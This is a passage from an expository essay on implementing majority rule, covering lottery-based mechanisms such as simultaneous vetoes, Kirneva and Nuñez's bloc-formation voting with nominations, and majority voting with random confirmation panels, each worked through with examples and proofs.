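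For rules that prescribe a single option, Xiong finds a necessary and sufficient condition that needs no assumption about ties. It is this form of monotonicity, except that in certain cases where a voter ranks the prescribed option last, tied with others, the condition does not rely on her to object. Without ties, this exception makes no difference. Xiong points out that Bochet and Benoît and Ok did not eliminate no-veto power entirely, because their assumptions about preferences ensure that genuine lotteries satisfy it trivially. This is correct and explains why ties were the weak point of the earlier theorems. With only two options and strict preferences, the approaches agree because attitudes to risk don't matter.

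A designer might instead weaken the monotonicity condition by using outcomes that the rule never prescribes. *Nash implementing social choice rules with restricted ranges* explains that the more of these outcomes a mechanism can use out of equilibrium, the weaker the condition the rule has to satisfy. A lottery between *a* and *b* is also an outcome that majority rule never prescribes, but a voter's opinion of it follows from her ranking of *a* and *b*. To learn more than that ranking, the designer would need an outcome on which opinions can vary independently of it, such as leaving the question to another body.

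Monotonicity also remains restrictive with lotteries when there are many options. Maskin and Sjöström show that if all strict profiles are possible, a monotonic rule that always selects exactly one option, and can select at least three different ones, must be dictatorial. Plurality rule and the Borda rule are not monotonic with three or more options, so the theorem of Bochet and of Benoît and Ok does not cover them either.

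The theorem also does not remove the integer game. Bochet acknowledges the criticism of such devices and leaves the design of simple lottery mechanisms to future work. The general theorem helps characterise what designers can implement, since checking Maskin monotonicity is much easier than searching for awkward outcomes, but it does not show them how to design a usable vote.

### Two voters

The theorem does not extend to two voters. When two people send conflicting messages, the designer can't tell which of them is objecting to a consensus, because there is no majority to compare them with. Danilov's characterisation needs an additional requirement in this case. With two people and no restriction on preferences, the only efficient rules that deterministic mechanisms can implement are dictatorial.

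Laslier, Núñez and Sanver (2021), in *A solution to the two-person implementation problem*, solve that problem with lotteries off the equilibrium path. Kirneva and Núñez (2021), in *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes*, describe the mechanism and extend it to more than two voters. Each voter simultaneously vetoes a fixed number of options, and the designer draws the winner at random from the options nobody vetoed. The total number of vetoes is one less than the number of options, so if no two vetoes coincide, exactly one option remains and there is no draw.

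With three options and one veto each, the outcomes are as follows, where "or" stands for an even draw.

| | 2 vetoes *a* | 2 vetoes *b* | 2 vetoes *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vetoes *a* | *b* or *c* | *c* | *b* |
| 1 vetoes *b* | *c* | *a* or *c* | *a* |
| 1 vetoes *c* | *b* | *a* | *a* or *b* |

Suppose that both voters rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* last, but each vetoes *a*. The result is a lottery between *b* and *c*. Voter 1 would rather veto *c*, which makes *b* certain. But then voter 2 would rather veto *b*, leaving *a*. Every equilibrium leads to *a*. If the designer replaced the lottery with *b* for certain, both vetoing *a* would be an equilibrium, because neither voter could get *a* by changing only their own veto. Both would then get their second choice even though they agree on the first.

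The mechanism also produces the compromise that random dictatorship failed to produce in the earlier example, where one voter ranked *a*, *c*, *b* and the other *b*, *c*, *a*. In the only equilibrium, each vetoes her worst option and *c* wins. In general, for two voters, the mechanism implements what Laslier, Núñez and Sanver call a *Pareto-and-veto* rule. It prescribes the efficient options that are not among either voter's *k* worst, where *k* is the number of options that voter can veto.

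Here lotteries off the equilibrium path make it possible to implement new rules, and the mechanism uses no integer game. But it doesn't help when two people choose between two options, because there is only one veto to assign and whoever holds it is a dictator.

### Voting in several stages

Lotteries add more when the mechanism has several stages and voters play a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which their strategies form an equilibrium from every point onward. Vartiainen (2007) had already completed the characterisation of the rules that designers can implement in this way, but applying it meant searching for suitable chains of voters and outcomes. Vartiainen (2006), in *Subgame perfect implementation of voting rules via randomized mechanisms*, showed that lotteries reduce the condition to something that is easy to check. There are at least three voters and three options, preferences over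 the options are strict, and voters maximise expected utility. The rule depends only on rankings and prescribes each option at some profile. A mechanism with stages and lotteries can then implement it if and only if the following holds:

whenever the rule prescribes *a* at R′ but not at R, some voter neither ranks *a* last at R′ nor ranks it first at R.

This condition is much weaker than Maskin monotonicity, which requires *a* to have fallen in somebody's ranking. Two different profiles always differ in how some voter j ranks some pair of options, say *b* and *c*, and a later stage can test j on that pair. Voter i, the voter in the condition, starts the test by objecting to *a*. The mechanism then moves to a lottery in which every option has some chance but i's worst option at R′ has most of it. Voter j can shift part of *c*'s chance to *b*, which she wants to do at R but not at R′, so her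 choice separates the two profiles even if nobody's opinion of *a* has changed. At R′, voter i has something to lose by objecting, since *a* is not her worst option. At R, she likes some other option better than *a*, so she may be willing to object.

With an odd number of voters, the condition holds for every rule that meets two requirements. The rule must prescribe the option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote, whenever one exists, and it must never prescribe an option that most voters rank last. Suppose that such a rule prescribes *a* at R′, and that every voter either ranks *a* last at R′ or ranks it first at R. Only a minority ranks *a* last at R′, so a majority ranks it first at R. It then beats every other option at R, so the rule prescribes it there too. Vartiainen's theorem also covers plurality voting with a runoff and the *top cycle*, the smallest set of options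 that each beat every option outside the set.

Ordinary plurality rule fails the condition. Suppose three voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *a*, *c*; and *c*, *a*, *b*. Each option has one first place, so plurality selects all three. If the second voter moves *a* to the top, *a* has two first places and wins alone. But the first two voters rank *c* last and the third ranks it first, both before and after the change, so nobody can start a test that would remove *c*. Vartiainen proves that no rule that adds up scores for ranks, including the Borda rule, satisfies the condition for every number of voters. Some well-known rules based on pairwise majorities, such as Copeland's, fail too.

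Adding stages lets a designer implement more rules only when there are options in the middle of people's rankings. With only two options, everyone ranks *a* either first or last, so Vartiainen's condition requires only that *a* remain prescribed if nobody has moved it from first to last. This is Maskin monotonicity, so a designer cannot implement any more two-option rules by adding stages than with a single vote with the right messages.

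## The bloc formation mechanism: one simultaneous vote with nominations

A single vote can implement majority rule for two options if voters can send the right messages. In the *bloc formation* mechanism of Kirneva and Nuñez, each voter votes for *a* or *b* and also names some of the other voters. If a majority of voters choose the same option and name only one another, that option wins outright. Otherwise the designer holds a lottery whose odds depend on who named whom. Voters don't have to report a preference profile or compete to name the highest number.

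### The rules

All n = 2p + 1 voters send their messages at the same time. Each votes for one option and nominates exactly p other voters. With five voters, each nominates two others. There are six pairs to choose from and two options to vote for, so each voter has 12 possible messages.

A *bloc* for an option is a group of voters such that

- the group has at least p + 1 members,
- every member votes for that option, and
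- every member nominates only other members of the group.

An option with a bloc wins for certain. The two options cannot both have blocs, because any two groups of p + 1 voters share at least one voter, who has only one vote.

If there is no bloc, the designer holds a lottery. The voters make np nominations altogether, and *a* wins with probability

(nominations received by people who voted for *a*) / np.

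To carry this out, the designer can pick a voter at random, pick one of her p nominees at random and choose the option that the nominee voted for. This resembles the random-ballot rule, except that voters no longer have equal weight. If nobody nominates a voter, her vote does not affect the odds, although her nominations still do. If everybody else nominates her, she has 2p of the np nominations, a share of 2/n, or 40 per cent with five voters.

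The designer can check for a bloc by hand. She lists everyone who voted for *b* and crosses out any voter who nominated somebody not on the list. Each removal may leave other voters with a nominee who is no longer listed, so she repeats the step until no more voters are crossed out. Any voters who remain form a bloc. There are always enough of them, because each remaining voter has p nominees who also remain.

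### Five voters who all vote for *b*

Suppose again that voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer *a* and voters 4 and 5 prefer *b*, but all five vote for *b*. This is an equilibrium in an ordinary majority vote. Kirneva and Nuñez's example adds the following nominations.

| Voter | Prefers | Votes for | Nominates | Nominations received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *b* | 4 and 5 | 4 |
| 2 | *a* | *b* | 1 and 3 | 1 |
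| 3 | *a* | *b* | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 4 | *b* | *b* | 1 and 5 | 2 |
| 5 | *b* | *b* | 1 and 4 | 2 |

There are two blocs for *b*. One contains all five voters, and the other contains only voters 1, 4 and 5, who nominate nobody outside their group. Option *b* therefore wins.

Now suppose voter 1 votes for *a* instead and keeps her nominations. The other four still vote for *b*, but each has nominated voter 1, so no group of them is a bloc. With only one vote, *a* has no bloc either. The designer therefore holds the lottery, and because voter 1 received four of the ten nominations, *a* wins with probability 4/10. Voter 1 gains by switching, so the original messages are not an equilibrium.

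Voters 2 and 3 also prefer *a*, but neither could have done this. If voter 2 switches, voters 1, 4 and 5 still form a bloc, and *b* still wins. The mechanism ensures only that at least one majority voter can break up a bloc for *b*, whereas the random-ballot rule makes every voter pivotal.

In this example, further changes can lead to the right result. If voter 2 also switches to *a*, the one nomination she received raises *a*'s chance of winning to 50 per cent. Voter 3 can then raise it to 60 per cent in the same way. Finally, voter 1 can nominate voters 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 5. Voters 1, 2 and 3 now form a bloc, and *a* wins for certain. Each change benefits the voter who makes it. Real voters might not adjust in this order, but their incentives can lead them to the right result, unlike those in an integer game.

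### The smallest bloc

Voter 1 could break up both blocs because she belonged to both. In general, whenever blocs exist, at least p + 1 voters belong to all of them.

If voter i belongs to two blocs for *b*, both contain all p of her nominees, because members nominate only other members. The overlap therefore contains at least p + 1 people. They all vote for *b* and, by the same reasoning, nominate only people in the overlap, so the overlap is itself a bloc. Repeating this for all the blocs leaves one that lies inside every other. This is the *effective bloc*, and there can be only one, since two such blocs would each have to contain the other.

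Kirneva and Nuñez treat the nominations as a directed network, with an arrow from each voter to each of her nominees. They call a bloc effective if every member can be reached from every other by following arrows. The smallest bloc is effective, because otherwise the members reachable from some starting point would form a smaller bloc. In the example, voters 1, 4 and 5 all nominate one another, but no path leads from them to voter 2 or 3.

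The argument depends on each voter making exactly p nominations, which makes the smallest possible bloc a bare majority. Suppose instead that each of the five voters nominated only one person, while a bloc still needed three members. Let all five vote for *b*, with voters 1, 2 and 3 nominating voter 4, voter 4 nominating voter 5, and voter 5 nominating voter 4. If any one of the majority voters 1, 2 and 3 switches to *a*, the other four still form a bloc, so *b* wins in equilibrium. With three nominations each, a bloc would need at least four members, so the three majority voters could not form one on their own.

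### Why no bloc for the minority's option survives

Suppose *a* is the majority option but there is a bloc for *b*. The effective bloc has at least p + 1 members, and at most p voters prefer *b*, so at least one member prefers *a*. Suppose such a member switches her vote to *a* and keeps her nominations.

No bloc for *b* remains after she switches. Such a bloc could not include her, and nobody else has changed their message, so it would already have been a bloc before she switched. That is impossible, because she belonged to every bloc that existed then.

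Her switch does not create a bloc for *a* either. Such a bloc would have to include her, since at most p others vote for *a*, but she still nominates people who vote for *b*. The designer therefore holds the lottery.

Finally, *a* has some chance of winning, because at least one other member of the effective bloc nominated her. If none had, the others would have nominated only one another and formed a smaller bloc without her.

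Her switch replaces a certain win for *b* with a lottery that *a* might win. She prefers this whatever her attitude to risk, so the original messages were not an equilibrium. She is like a false supporter in Maskin's mechanism, except that switching gives her only a chance of *a* rather than *a* for certain.

### Why no lottery survives

The designer must also ensure that no equilibrium leads to a lottery. Kirneva and Nuñez's proof covers lotteries in which either option could win. It omits the case where there is no bloc but everyone who received a nomination votes for *b*, so the "lottery" elects *b* for certain.

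When there is no bloc, the voters for each option receive at least one of the np nominations. To see why, suppose that everyone who received a nomination votes for the same option. These voters nominate only each other, because anyone they nominate has received a nomination. There are at least p + 1 of them, since each nominates p others. They therefore form a bloc. With five voters and no bloc, each option thus has a chance of at least 10 per cent.

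Now suppose that some combination of messages leads to a lottery and is an equilibrium. Two things must then be true.

Everyone who received a nomination must be voting for her favourite. Otherwise she could switch to it, which would either raise its chance or complete a bloc for it. Her switch could not complete a bloc for the other option, because she would not be in that bloc.

The voters must also use their nominations well. Someone who prefers *a* will not nominate a person who votes for *b* if she could nominate one who votes for *a* instead. Switching would either raise *a*'s chance by 1/np or, better still, complete a bloc for *a*. The same holds for voters who prefer *b*.

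Suppose first that all the majority voters vote for *a*. For each of them, at least p others vote for *a*, so she nominates only people who vote for *a*. Since these people have received a nomination, they are voting for their favourite and must be majority voters too. The majority voters therefore nominate only one another and form a bloc, so there is no lottery after all.

Suppose instead that some majority voter, say voter 3, votes for *b*. Then nobody can have nominated her, because otherwise she would want to switch. There are at most p voters in the minority, so each minority voter can nominate at most p − 1 other minority voters and must give at least one nomination to a majority voter. That majority voter has received a nomination, so she votes for *a*. The minority voter would do better to nominate voter 3 instead, because voter 3 is voting for the minority's favourite, so these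 messages are not an equilibrium.

If everyone prefers *a*, there is no minority voter to make this change. But then everyone who received a nomination votes for *a*, and these voters form a bloc for *a*, by the argument that ruled out a lottery with a certain winner.

So in every equilibrium without randomising there is a bloc for *a*, and *a* wins for certain.

### The equilibria that remain

An equilibrium exists in which p + 1 majority voters vote for *a* and nominate one another. They get the outcome they want, and nobody outside the group can break it up.

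More generally, the effective bloc in any pure equilibrium cannot include a minority voter, because she could switch to *b* and bring about a lottery. It therefore consists of at least p + 1 majority voters, all of whom vote truthfully for *a*. The rest may vote either way, because they do not affect the result.

Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer *a* and voters 4 and 5 prefer *b*. In a pure equilibrium, each majority voter must vote for *a* and nominate the other two majority voters, while voters 4 and 5 can each send any of their 12 messages. This gives 144 pure equilibria among the 248,832 possible combinations of messages, and *a* wins in all of them.

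These equilibria are also stable against deviations by groups. Unlike in Maskin's mechanism, voters 4 and 5 cannot disrupt the result even if they act together. Any group that could change the result would have to include a majority voter from the effective bloc, and she would lose by taking part. As long as voters 4 and 5 vote for *b*, voters 1, 2 and 3 strictly prefer to send their equilibrium messages, because if any one of them changed her vote or her nominations, *a* would no longer win for certain.

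In composing her message, a voter will find it harder to decide whom to nominate than how to vote. Kirneva and Nuñez point out that if she keeps her nominations fixed, voting for her favourite never hurts her, whatever the others do. If she is outside every bloc, voting for her favourite can only improve its odds or have no effect. If she is in a bloc for the option she dislikes, voting for her favourite can break up the bloc.

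### How nominations identify the right dissenter

On an ordinary ballot, a majority voter who breaks up a false consensus looks the same to the designer as a minority voter who disagrees with the rest. Nominations let her treat the two differently.

In bloc formation, a lone dissenter can change the result only if the others have included her in their bloc. Suppose only voter 1 prefers *a*. The other four can vote for *b* and nominate one another, and voter 1 cannot change the result. If most voters prefer *a*, however, those who prefer *b* are too few to form a bloc without someone who prefers *a*, and that person can always leave.

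The mechanism is not a voting mechanism in Xiong's sense, because any message that supports *a* can sometimes prevent a certain win for *a* that another message would have secured. Suppose that voters 1, 4 and 5 form a bloc for *a*, while voters 2 and 3 vote for *b*. If voter 1 votes for *a* but nominates voters 2 and 3, the bloc breaks up. Those nominations would be right if the bloc were voters 1, 2 and 3, so no list of nominees works in every case.

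### What happens without this lottery

The mechanism's success depends on the exact lottery. If the designer changes what happens when there is no bloc, bad equilibria return. The table gives examples for the same five voters.

| Outcome if there is no bloc | A bad equilibrium | Chance of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *b* wins | All vote for *b* | 100% |
| The option with more votes wins | All vote for *b* | 100% |
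| The option whose voters received more nominations wins | All vote for *b* | 100% |
| A fair coin decides | All vote truthfully, but 1, 2 and 3 each nominate 4 and 5 | 50% |
| One of the five votes, drawn at random, decides | All vote truthfully, but 1, 2 and 3 each nominate 4 and 5 | 40% |
| One of the ten nominations, drawn at random, decides | None | 0% |

The first three rows use the nominations from the earlier example. Voter 1 can still break up both blocs by switching to *a*, but if *b* is the fixed default, this no longer helps her because *b* wins anyway. Making *a* the default would solve the problem at this preference profile but create the opposite problem whenever most voters preferred *b*.

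If the option with more votes wins, *b* is still ahead by four to one. A bloc always contains a majority of the votes, so the nominations become irrelevant under this rule and the mechanism reduces to an ordinary majority vote.

Counting nominations without a lottery does not work either. When voter 1 switches, *a* has four nominations and *b* has six, so *b* still wins. A lottery is useful because a voter can then gain by moving the total, even if she cannot move it past one half.

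A fair coin gives voter 1 a reason to break up the blocs, but it can also leave the voters with a coin toss that none of them can avoid alone. If voters 1, 2 and 3 all vote for *a* but nominate voters 4 and 5, none of the three can form a bloc or improve the coin's fixed odds by changing only her own message. Drawing one of the five votes at random instead gives everyone a reason to vote truthfully, but still gives nobody a reason to correct her nominations.

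Under Kirneva and Nuñez's rule, such mistakes do not form an equilibrium. Suppose voters 4 and 5 nominate each other and voter 1. Voter 1 then has two of the ten nominations and the other majority voters have none, so *a* has a 20 per cent chance. If voter 1 nominates voters 2 and 3 instead, this rises to 40 per cent. If voter 2 then nominates voters 1 and 3, it rises to 60 per cent. Once voter 3 nominates voters 1 and 2, there is a bloc and *a* wins for certain. The odds therefore have to depend on votes, to encourage people to vote truthfully, and on nominations, to encourage them to find their allies.

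The incentives get smaller as the electorate grows. Suppose that 101 people all vote for *b*, sit in a circle and each nominate the next 50. Everyone then belongs to the effective bloc and has received 50 of the 5,050 nominations. A person who prefers *a* can give it a chance of about 1 per cent by switching her vote. If only one person had nominated her, she could give it a chance of only one in 5,050. Under the random-ballot rule with ε = 0.05, switching would raise *a*'s chance by about 0.05 percentage points. Bloc formation raises it by about twenty times as much, and causes no wrong decisions as long as the voters reach an equilibrium. The incentive is still weak for someone who finds it unpleasant to dissent.

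### Nominating supporters or reporting everyone's preferences

Nominations and Maskin's preference profiles both give the designer information about who prefers what. A voter who votes for *a* and nominates p others is in effect claiming that they all prefer *a*. If the claim is true, *a* is the majority option, and the designer does not need to know what anyone else wants.

With five voters, each voter has 12 possible messages in bloc formation and 320 in the modulo version of Maskin's mechanism, where she announces one of two options, one of 32 profiles and one of five numbers. With 101 voters, even bloc formation gives each voter about 2 × 10²⁹ possible messages, although each message is only a vote and a list of 50 names. Saijo's version of Maskin's mechanism, in which voters report only their own preference and a neighbour's, requires much less information on each ballot.

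Voters also need to know less in bloc formation if the majority is comfortable. If 60 of the 101 voters prefer *a*, each of them has 59 possible allies and needs to name only 50. The 60 form a bloc as long as they all vote for *a* and nominate only each other, so they do not have to coordinate on the same names. Similarly, if four out of five voters prefer *a*, each can nominate any of three pairs of allies, and all 81 combinations produce a bloc.

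This advantage disappears when the majority is bare. If 51 voters prefer *a*, each must name all 50 of the others. A voter who can do this knows everyone's preference, since the remaining 50 must prefer *b*. Voters therefore need the most knowledge in close votes, when a single wrong name can prevent a bloc. Maskin's mechanism requires this much knowledge in every case. It also requires the minority to make the same announcement as the majority, whereas in bloc formation the majority can ignore what the minority sends.

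The mechanism also has the practical drawback that ballots can't be anonymous. Whoever counts them has to know who sent each one, because a bloc depends on which voters nominated which others. This may be acceptable to a committee that already votes by a show of hands, but many electorates regard the secret ballot as protection against pressure. A list of a voter's presumed allies might also reveal more about her than her vote does.

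The rules also include no message for abstaining. A bloc needs p + 1 of all n voters, so if only 60 of 101 people took part, 51 of them would have to vote for the same option and nominate only one another. Kirneva and Nuñez handle abstention in a different mechanism, in which some voters confirm the result after an initial vote.

### An even number of voters

Kirneva and Nuñez assume an odd number of voters to simplify the notation and note that several of their results extend to even numbers. Bloc formation also extends, as long as one option has a strict majority. With n = 2p voters, each voter still has p nominations and a bloc needs at least p + 1 members. The minority then has at most p − 1 members, and every step of the proof still works.

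Suppose instead that there is a tie, with voters 1 and 2 preferring *a* and voters 3 and 4 preferring *b*. Each voter nominates two others, and a bloc needs three members. Any bloc would have to include someone who prefers the other option, and she would break it up. So there is no bloc in equilibrium, and the designer has to hold the lottery.

By the same reasoning as before, everyone votes truthfully. Each voter nominates her one ally and has to give her other nomination to an opponent. The two people who vote for *a* receive four of the eight nominations, so each option wins with probability one half. With p supporters on each side, each side receives p² of the 2p² nominations, so the odds are always even.

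For most committees, this is a reasonable way to break a tie, but it does not fully implement majority rule as Kirneva and Nuñez define it for even numbers. On their definition, both *a* and *b* are majority options at a tie, so some equilibria should select *a* for certain and others *b*. The unchanged mechanism has neither kind of equilibrium. It implements a slightly different rule, in which the majority decides and a fair coin breaks ties, so the lottery actually takes place when there is a tie. A committee that wants the status quo to survive a tie would have to change the mechanism.

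### Randomised messages

The proof so far assumes that voters do not choose their messages at random. *Strengthening incentives for truth-telling in Majority voting*, which appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in May 2026, extends the result to mixed equilibria and presents bloc formation as a finite mechanism that fully implements majority rule in pure and mixed strategies. Bloc formation does not need an infinite set of messages, as integer games do, or *transfers* (payments that the designer makes or collects out of equilibrium). Earlier mechanisms that fully implemented the rule relied on one or the other.

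## A vote followed by random confirmation

Nominations let a dissenter break up a false consensus, but they complicate the ballot. A designer can keep only *a* and *b* on the ballot by holding the vote in stages. The standard example is *roll-call voting*, in which voters announce their votes in turn and the option with more votes wins. It implements majority rule in subgame perfect equilibrium without a lottery, but takes up to 2p + 1 steps. Kirneva and Nuñez use an off-equilibrium lottery to shorten the process. In their mechanism, everyone votes at once, and the designer then asks randomly drawn voters, one at a time, to approve the winner.

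### Roll-call voting

We can solve a roll call by working backward from the last voter. If the result is not already settled, she decides it and chooses her favourite. The voter before her can predict this, and the same reasoning applies back to the first voter. So at any point, the winner will be the option that would win if everyone still to vote voted truthfully. At the start, that is the majority option.

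Suppose voters 1 to 5 vote in that order, the first three prefer *a*, and the last two prefer *b*. If voter 1 votes for *b*, she can foresee that voters 4 and 5 will give *b* a total of three votes. She therefore votes for *a*, and so do voters 2 and 3. If all five planned to vote for *b* regardless of earlier votes, their plans would still form a Nash equilibrium, because no voter could change the outcome alone. But the plans are not subgame perfect. If voters 1 and 2 voted for *a*, voter 3 could make *a* win by doing the same, so following her plan to vote for *b* would be against her interest.

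Roll calls are also less vulnerable to outside pressure, as Bolle (2017) explains in *Simultaneous and Sequential Voting under General Decision Rules*. Suppose seven members of parliament vote on a government bill. The five from the governing party privately oppose it and the two from the opposition privately like it, but each would face a small penalty for breaking with their party. All seven care more about the bill than about the penalty. In a simultaneous vote, the only equilibrium without randomising is for everyone to follow the party line, and the bill passes by five to two. No rebel could stop it alone, so none will risk the penalty. In a roll call, the five who oppose the bill defeat it in the unique subgame perfect equilibrium. Bolle credits this result to Groseclose and Milyo and extends it to voters with unequal weights and to rules that require several majorities at once.

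The theory depends on voters looking ahead, and the evidence that they do so is mixed. *Backward Induction in the Wild* (Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby, 2018) found that early voters in the US Senate free ride on later ones, but *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress?* (Zelizer, 2025) found no such pattern in recent congresses. Roll calls are also slow. Even if the clerk stops as soon as one option has a majority, 101 voters need between 51 and 101 steps. Kirneva and Nuñez also mention that when voters share a goal but have different information, later voters may follow earlier ones instead of using their own information.

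### The rules of random confirmation

Kirneva and Nuñez call their mechanism "Majority voting with random checks". With n = 2p + 1 voters it works as follows.

1. All voters vote for *a* or *b* at the same time, and the designer announces the votes.
2. She puts the voters in a random order, with every order equally likely.
3. She asks the first p + 1 of them in turn whether they approve the option that won the vote. As soon as one approves, that option is the outcome.
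4. If all p + 1 refuse, she draws one of the original ballots at random, and the option marked on it wins.

The p + 1 voters who may have to answer form a panel. With a bare majority, only this size works. At most p voters are in the minority, so a panel of p + 1 always includes a majority voter who can approve the right winner. A smaller panel might consist entirely of minority voters, and a larger one would always include a minority voter, who would approve the wrong winner.

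The designer must also draw the panel after the vote. If the five voters knew beforehand that voters 1, 2 and 5 would be on it, they could all vote for *b* in equilibrium, because voter 5 would approve *b* however voter 1 voted.

### Solving the mechanism backwards

If a panel member approves the winner of the vote, it is certain to be chosen. If she refuses, either a later member approves it or the random ballot decides. So she never gains by refusing the winner if she prefers it, or by approving it if she prefers the other option. Unlike in a roll call, members at this stage don't need a long chain of reasoning about what others will do.

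The last panel member strictly prefers to answer truthfully, unless the vote was unanimous, in which case the draw can produce only one result. Earlier members may be indifferent. If voter 1 likes the winner and knows that voter 2, who comes later, likes it too, she can refuse and leave the approval to voter 2. Her refusal makes the process longer without changing the outcome. After any non-unanimous vote, the winner stands if at least one panel member prefers it, and otherwise the random ballot decides.

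Let *a* be the majority option. If *a* wins the vote, some panel member prefers it, so *a* is certain to be the outcome. It remains to show that *a* wins the vote in every equilibrium without randomising.

Suppose fewer than p + 1 people vote for *a*. At least p + 1 prefer it, so some majority voter is voting for *b*. If she switches, there are two possibilities:

- Her vote is the one that *a* needed to win. The outcome is then *a* for certain, whereas before *b* had some chance.
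- Option *b* still wins the vote. If the panel includes a minority voter, *b* is the outcome, just as it would have been without the switch. But the panel may consist entirely of majority voters. They all refuse, and her switch has raised *a*'s chance in the draw by 1/n.

She gains in both cases, so the original votes were not part of an equilibrium. Truthful voting is part of an equilibrium, because majority voters already get *a* and minority voters cannot stop it.

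With the panel, a lone vote for *a* can change the result only if most people prefer *a*, which no ordinary ballot can ensure. If voter 1 is the only person who prefers *a*, every panel includes someone who approves *b*, so her vote has no effect. Her vote can change the result when most people prefer *a* because some panels will then refuse *b*.

As in a roll call, subgame perfection is essential. If voters 1, 2 and 3 planned to approve *b* regardless, everyone voting for *b* would still be a Nash equilibrium. But a majority voter who comes last on the panel would not carry out such a plan if they could bring about a lottery instead.

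### One deviation among five voters

Let voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer *a*, and suppose all five vote for *b*. If voter 1 switches, *b* wins the vote by four to one. There are ten possible panels of three, and nine of them include voter 4 or 5, who approves *b*. With probability 1/10 the panel consists of voters 1, 2 and 3. They all refuse, and the designer draws voter 1's ballot with probability 1/5. Switching therefore raises *a*'s chance from zero to

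1/10 × 1/5 = 1/50, or 2 per cent.

If voter 2 also switches, the chance rises to 4 per cent. If voter 3 joins them, *a* wins the vote and its chance jumps to 100 per cent.

If the designer replaced the random ballot with a fair coin, the bad equilibrium in which everyone votes for *b* would remain. A panel of voters 1, 2 and 3 would still refuse to confirm *b*, so *a* would win with probability 5 per cent. But voter 1 could not raise this probability by changing her ballot, since neither the panel nor the coin depends on it.

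If everyone votes truthfully and panel members who like the winner approve at once, the designer has to ask (n + 1)/(m + 1) people on average before the winner is confirmed, where m is the number who prefer *a*. This average is 1.5 in the five-voter example and just under two with 51 supporters among 101 voters. Even if everyone who can leave the approval to someone else does so, the mechanism takes at most p + 2 stages including the vote, or 52 for 101 voters. In the doctoral thesis *Strategic information provision in multidimensional environments*, Kirneva (2024) presents this saving over roll-call voting as the main advantage of the sequential mechanism.

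### How fast the incentive shrinks

For the first person to leave a false consensus on *b*, the gain in *a*'s chance is

(1/n) · C(m, p + 1) / C(n, p + 1),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from m. The second factor is the probability that everyone on the panel prefers *a*. With a bare majority, only one panel qualifies, and the number of possible panels grows very fast. The table compares the gain with that in bloc formation when the voters in the false consensus have spread their nominations evenly.

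| Voters | Chance that the whole panel prefers *a* | Gain with random confirmation | Gain with bloc formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/10 | 1/50 | 1/5 |
| 11 | 1/462 | 1/5,082 | 1/11 |
| 101 | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 5 × 10⁻³² | 1/101 |

In the earlier example of bloc formation, voter 1 gained even more by switching, a 4/10 chance of *a*, because all the others had nominated her. Voters 2 and 3 gained nothing, whereas random confirmation gives all three majority voters the same gain of 1/50. Bloc formation offers the larger gain because breaking up the bloc always leads to a lottery, while random confirmation leads to one only if an unlikely panel is drawn.

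If voter 1 would pay $10,000 to get *a* instead of *b*, her switch is worth $200 to her among five voters, about $2 among eleven, and far less than a cent among 101. Even if 101 voters had held one such vote every second since the Big Bang, the odds against ever drawing the required panel would be hundreds of billions to one.

In equilibrium theory, even this small gain should be enough, because a voter who expects a landslide for *b* has no other reason to prefer one vote to the other. But a slight preference for honesty would also be enough to make her vote for *a* in an ordinary majority vote, without any panel. A small penalty could also outweigh the gain. If the seven members of parliament used random confirmation, a government member who rebelled would lower the bill's chance of passing by 1/49, since the panel would consist entirely of opponents with probability 1/7 and an extra ballot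 against the bill would add 1/7 to their side's chance in the draw. The whip could keep her in line with a penalty slightly larger than 1/49 of the value she places on stopping the bill. With 101 members, a much smaller penalty would be enough.

A larger majority increases the gain, but only slowly. With eleven voters, the gain is 1.7 per cent if nine of them prefer *a*. With 101 voters, it is about 7 × 10⁻²² if 60 prefer *a*, and one in 430,000 if 90 do. The incentive is therefore plausible in a small committee or when nearly everyone agrees, but in a large and evenly divided electorate it is too small to matter in practice.

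The designer could strengthen voter 1's incentive to switch by drawing a smaller panel, if she were willing to accept mistakes. With two panel members instead of three, voter 1 would gain 6 per cent by switching. But after a truthful vote of three to two, the panel would consist of voters 4 and 5 with probability 1/10. They would refuse *a*, and *b* would then win the draw two times in five. The designer would thus get the wrong result 4 per cent of the time, which brings back the problem of lotteries in equilibrium.

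### The outcome is guaranteed, but sincerity is not

Kirneva and Nuñez write that at least p + 1 people who prefer the majority option are sincere in every equilibrium. Their proof shows only that at least p + 1 people *vote* for that option, and some of them may prefer the minority option.

Suppose voter 1 votes for *b* and the other four vote for *a*. Option *a* wins by four to one and the panel approves it. Voters 1, 2 and 3 get their favourite, so they have no reason to change anything. If voter 4 or voter 5 switches to *b*, *a* still wins by three to two, and the panel still includes someone who approves it. These votes are therefore part of an equilibrium, but only voters 2 and 3 are members of the majority who vote sincerely, one fewer than the remark requires.

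The mechanism keeps all seven combinations of votes that elect *a* in equilibrium under ordinary majority voting and removes the six that elect *b*. In larger groups, the votes can differ much more from the voters' preferences. With 51 supporters of *a* among 101 voters, there is an equilibrium in which the 50 minority voters and two majority voters vote for *a*, while the other 49 majority voters vote for *b*. The right option wins, but 99 of the 101 voters have voted against their own preferences, so a designer cannot use the count to measure the winner's support.

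### When voters are unsure of one another's preferences

The analysis so far assumes that voters know one another's preferences, but Kirneva and Nuñez also prove that random confirmation works when each voter knows only her own. They use *sequential equilibrium*, in which every voter's choices are best given her beliefs, even after unexpected votes, and those beliefs are consistent with the strategies.

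The paper first assumes that each voter regards the others' preferences as independent draws with the same probability of favouring *a*, but two weaker conditions are enough. Each voter must think it possible that the others are split p against p. And learning that one person prefers *b* must never rule out that everyone in some group without her prefers *a*, or the reverse. Two factions known to disagree on everything would violate the second condition.

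The panel stage works as before. A member who likes the winner approves it unless she is sure that a later member will. The main step concerns the vote. If voter 1 prefers *a*, voting for *a* never hurts her, whatever strategies the others follow. It strictly helps if the true majority option does not lead among the other 2p ballots. In that case, either those ballots are tied and hers determines the winner of the vote, or the wrong option leads and the panel might refuse it, in which case her ballot would count in the draw.

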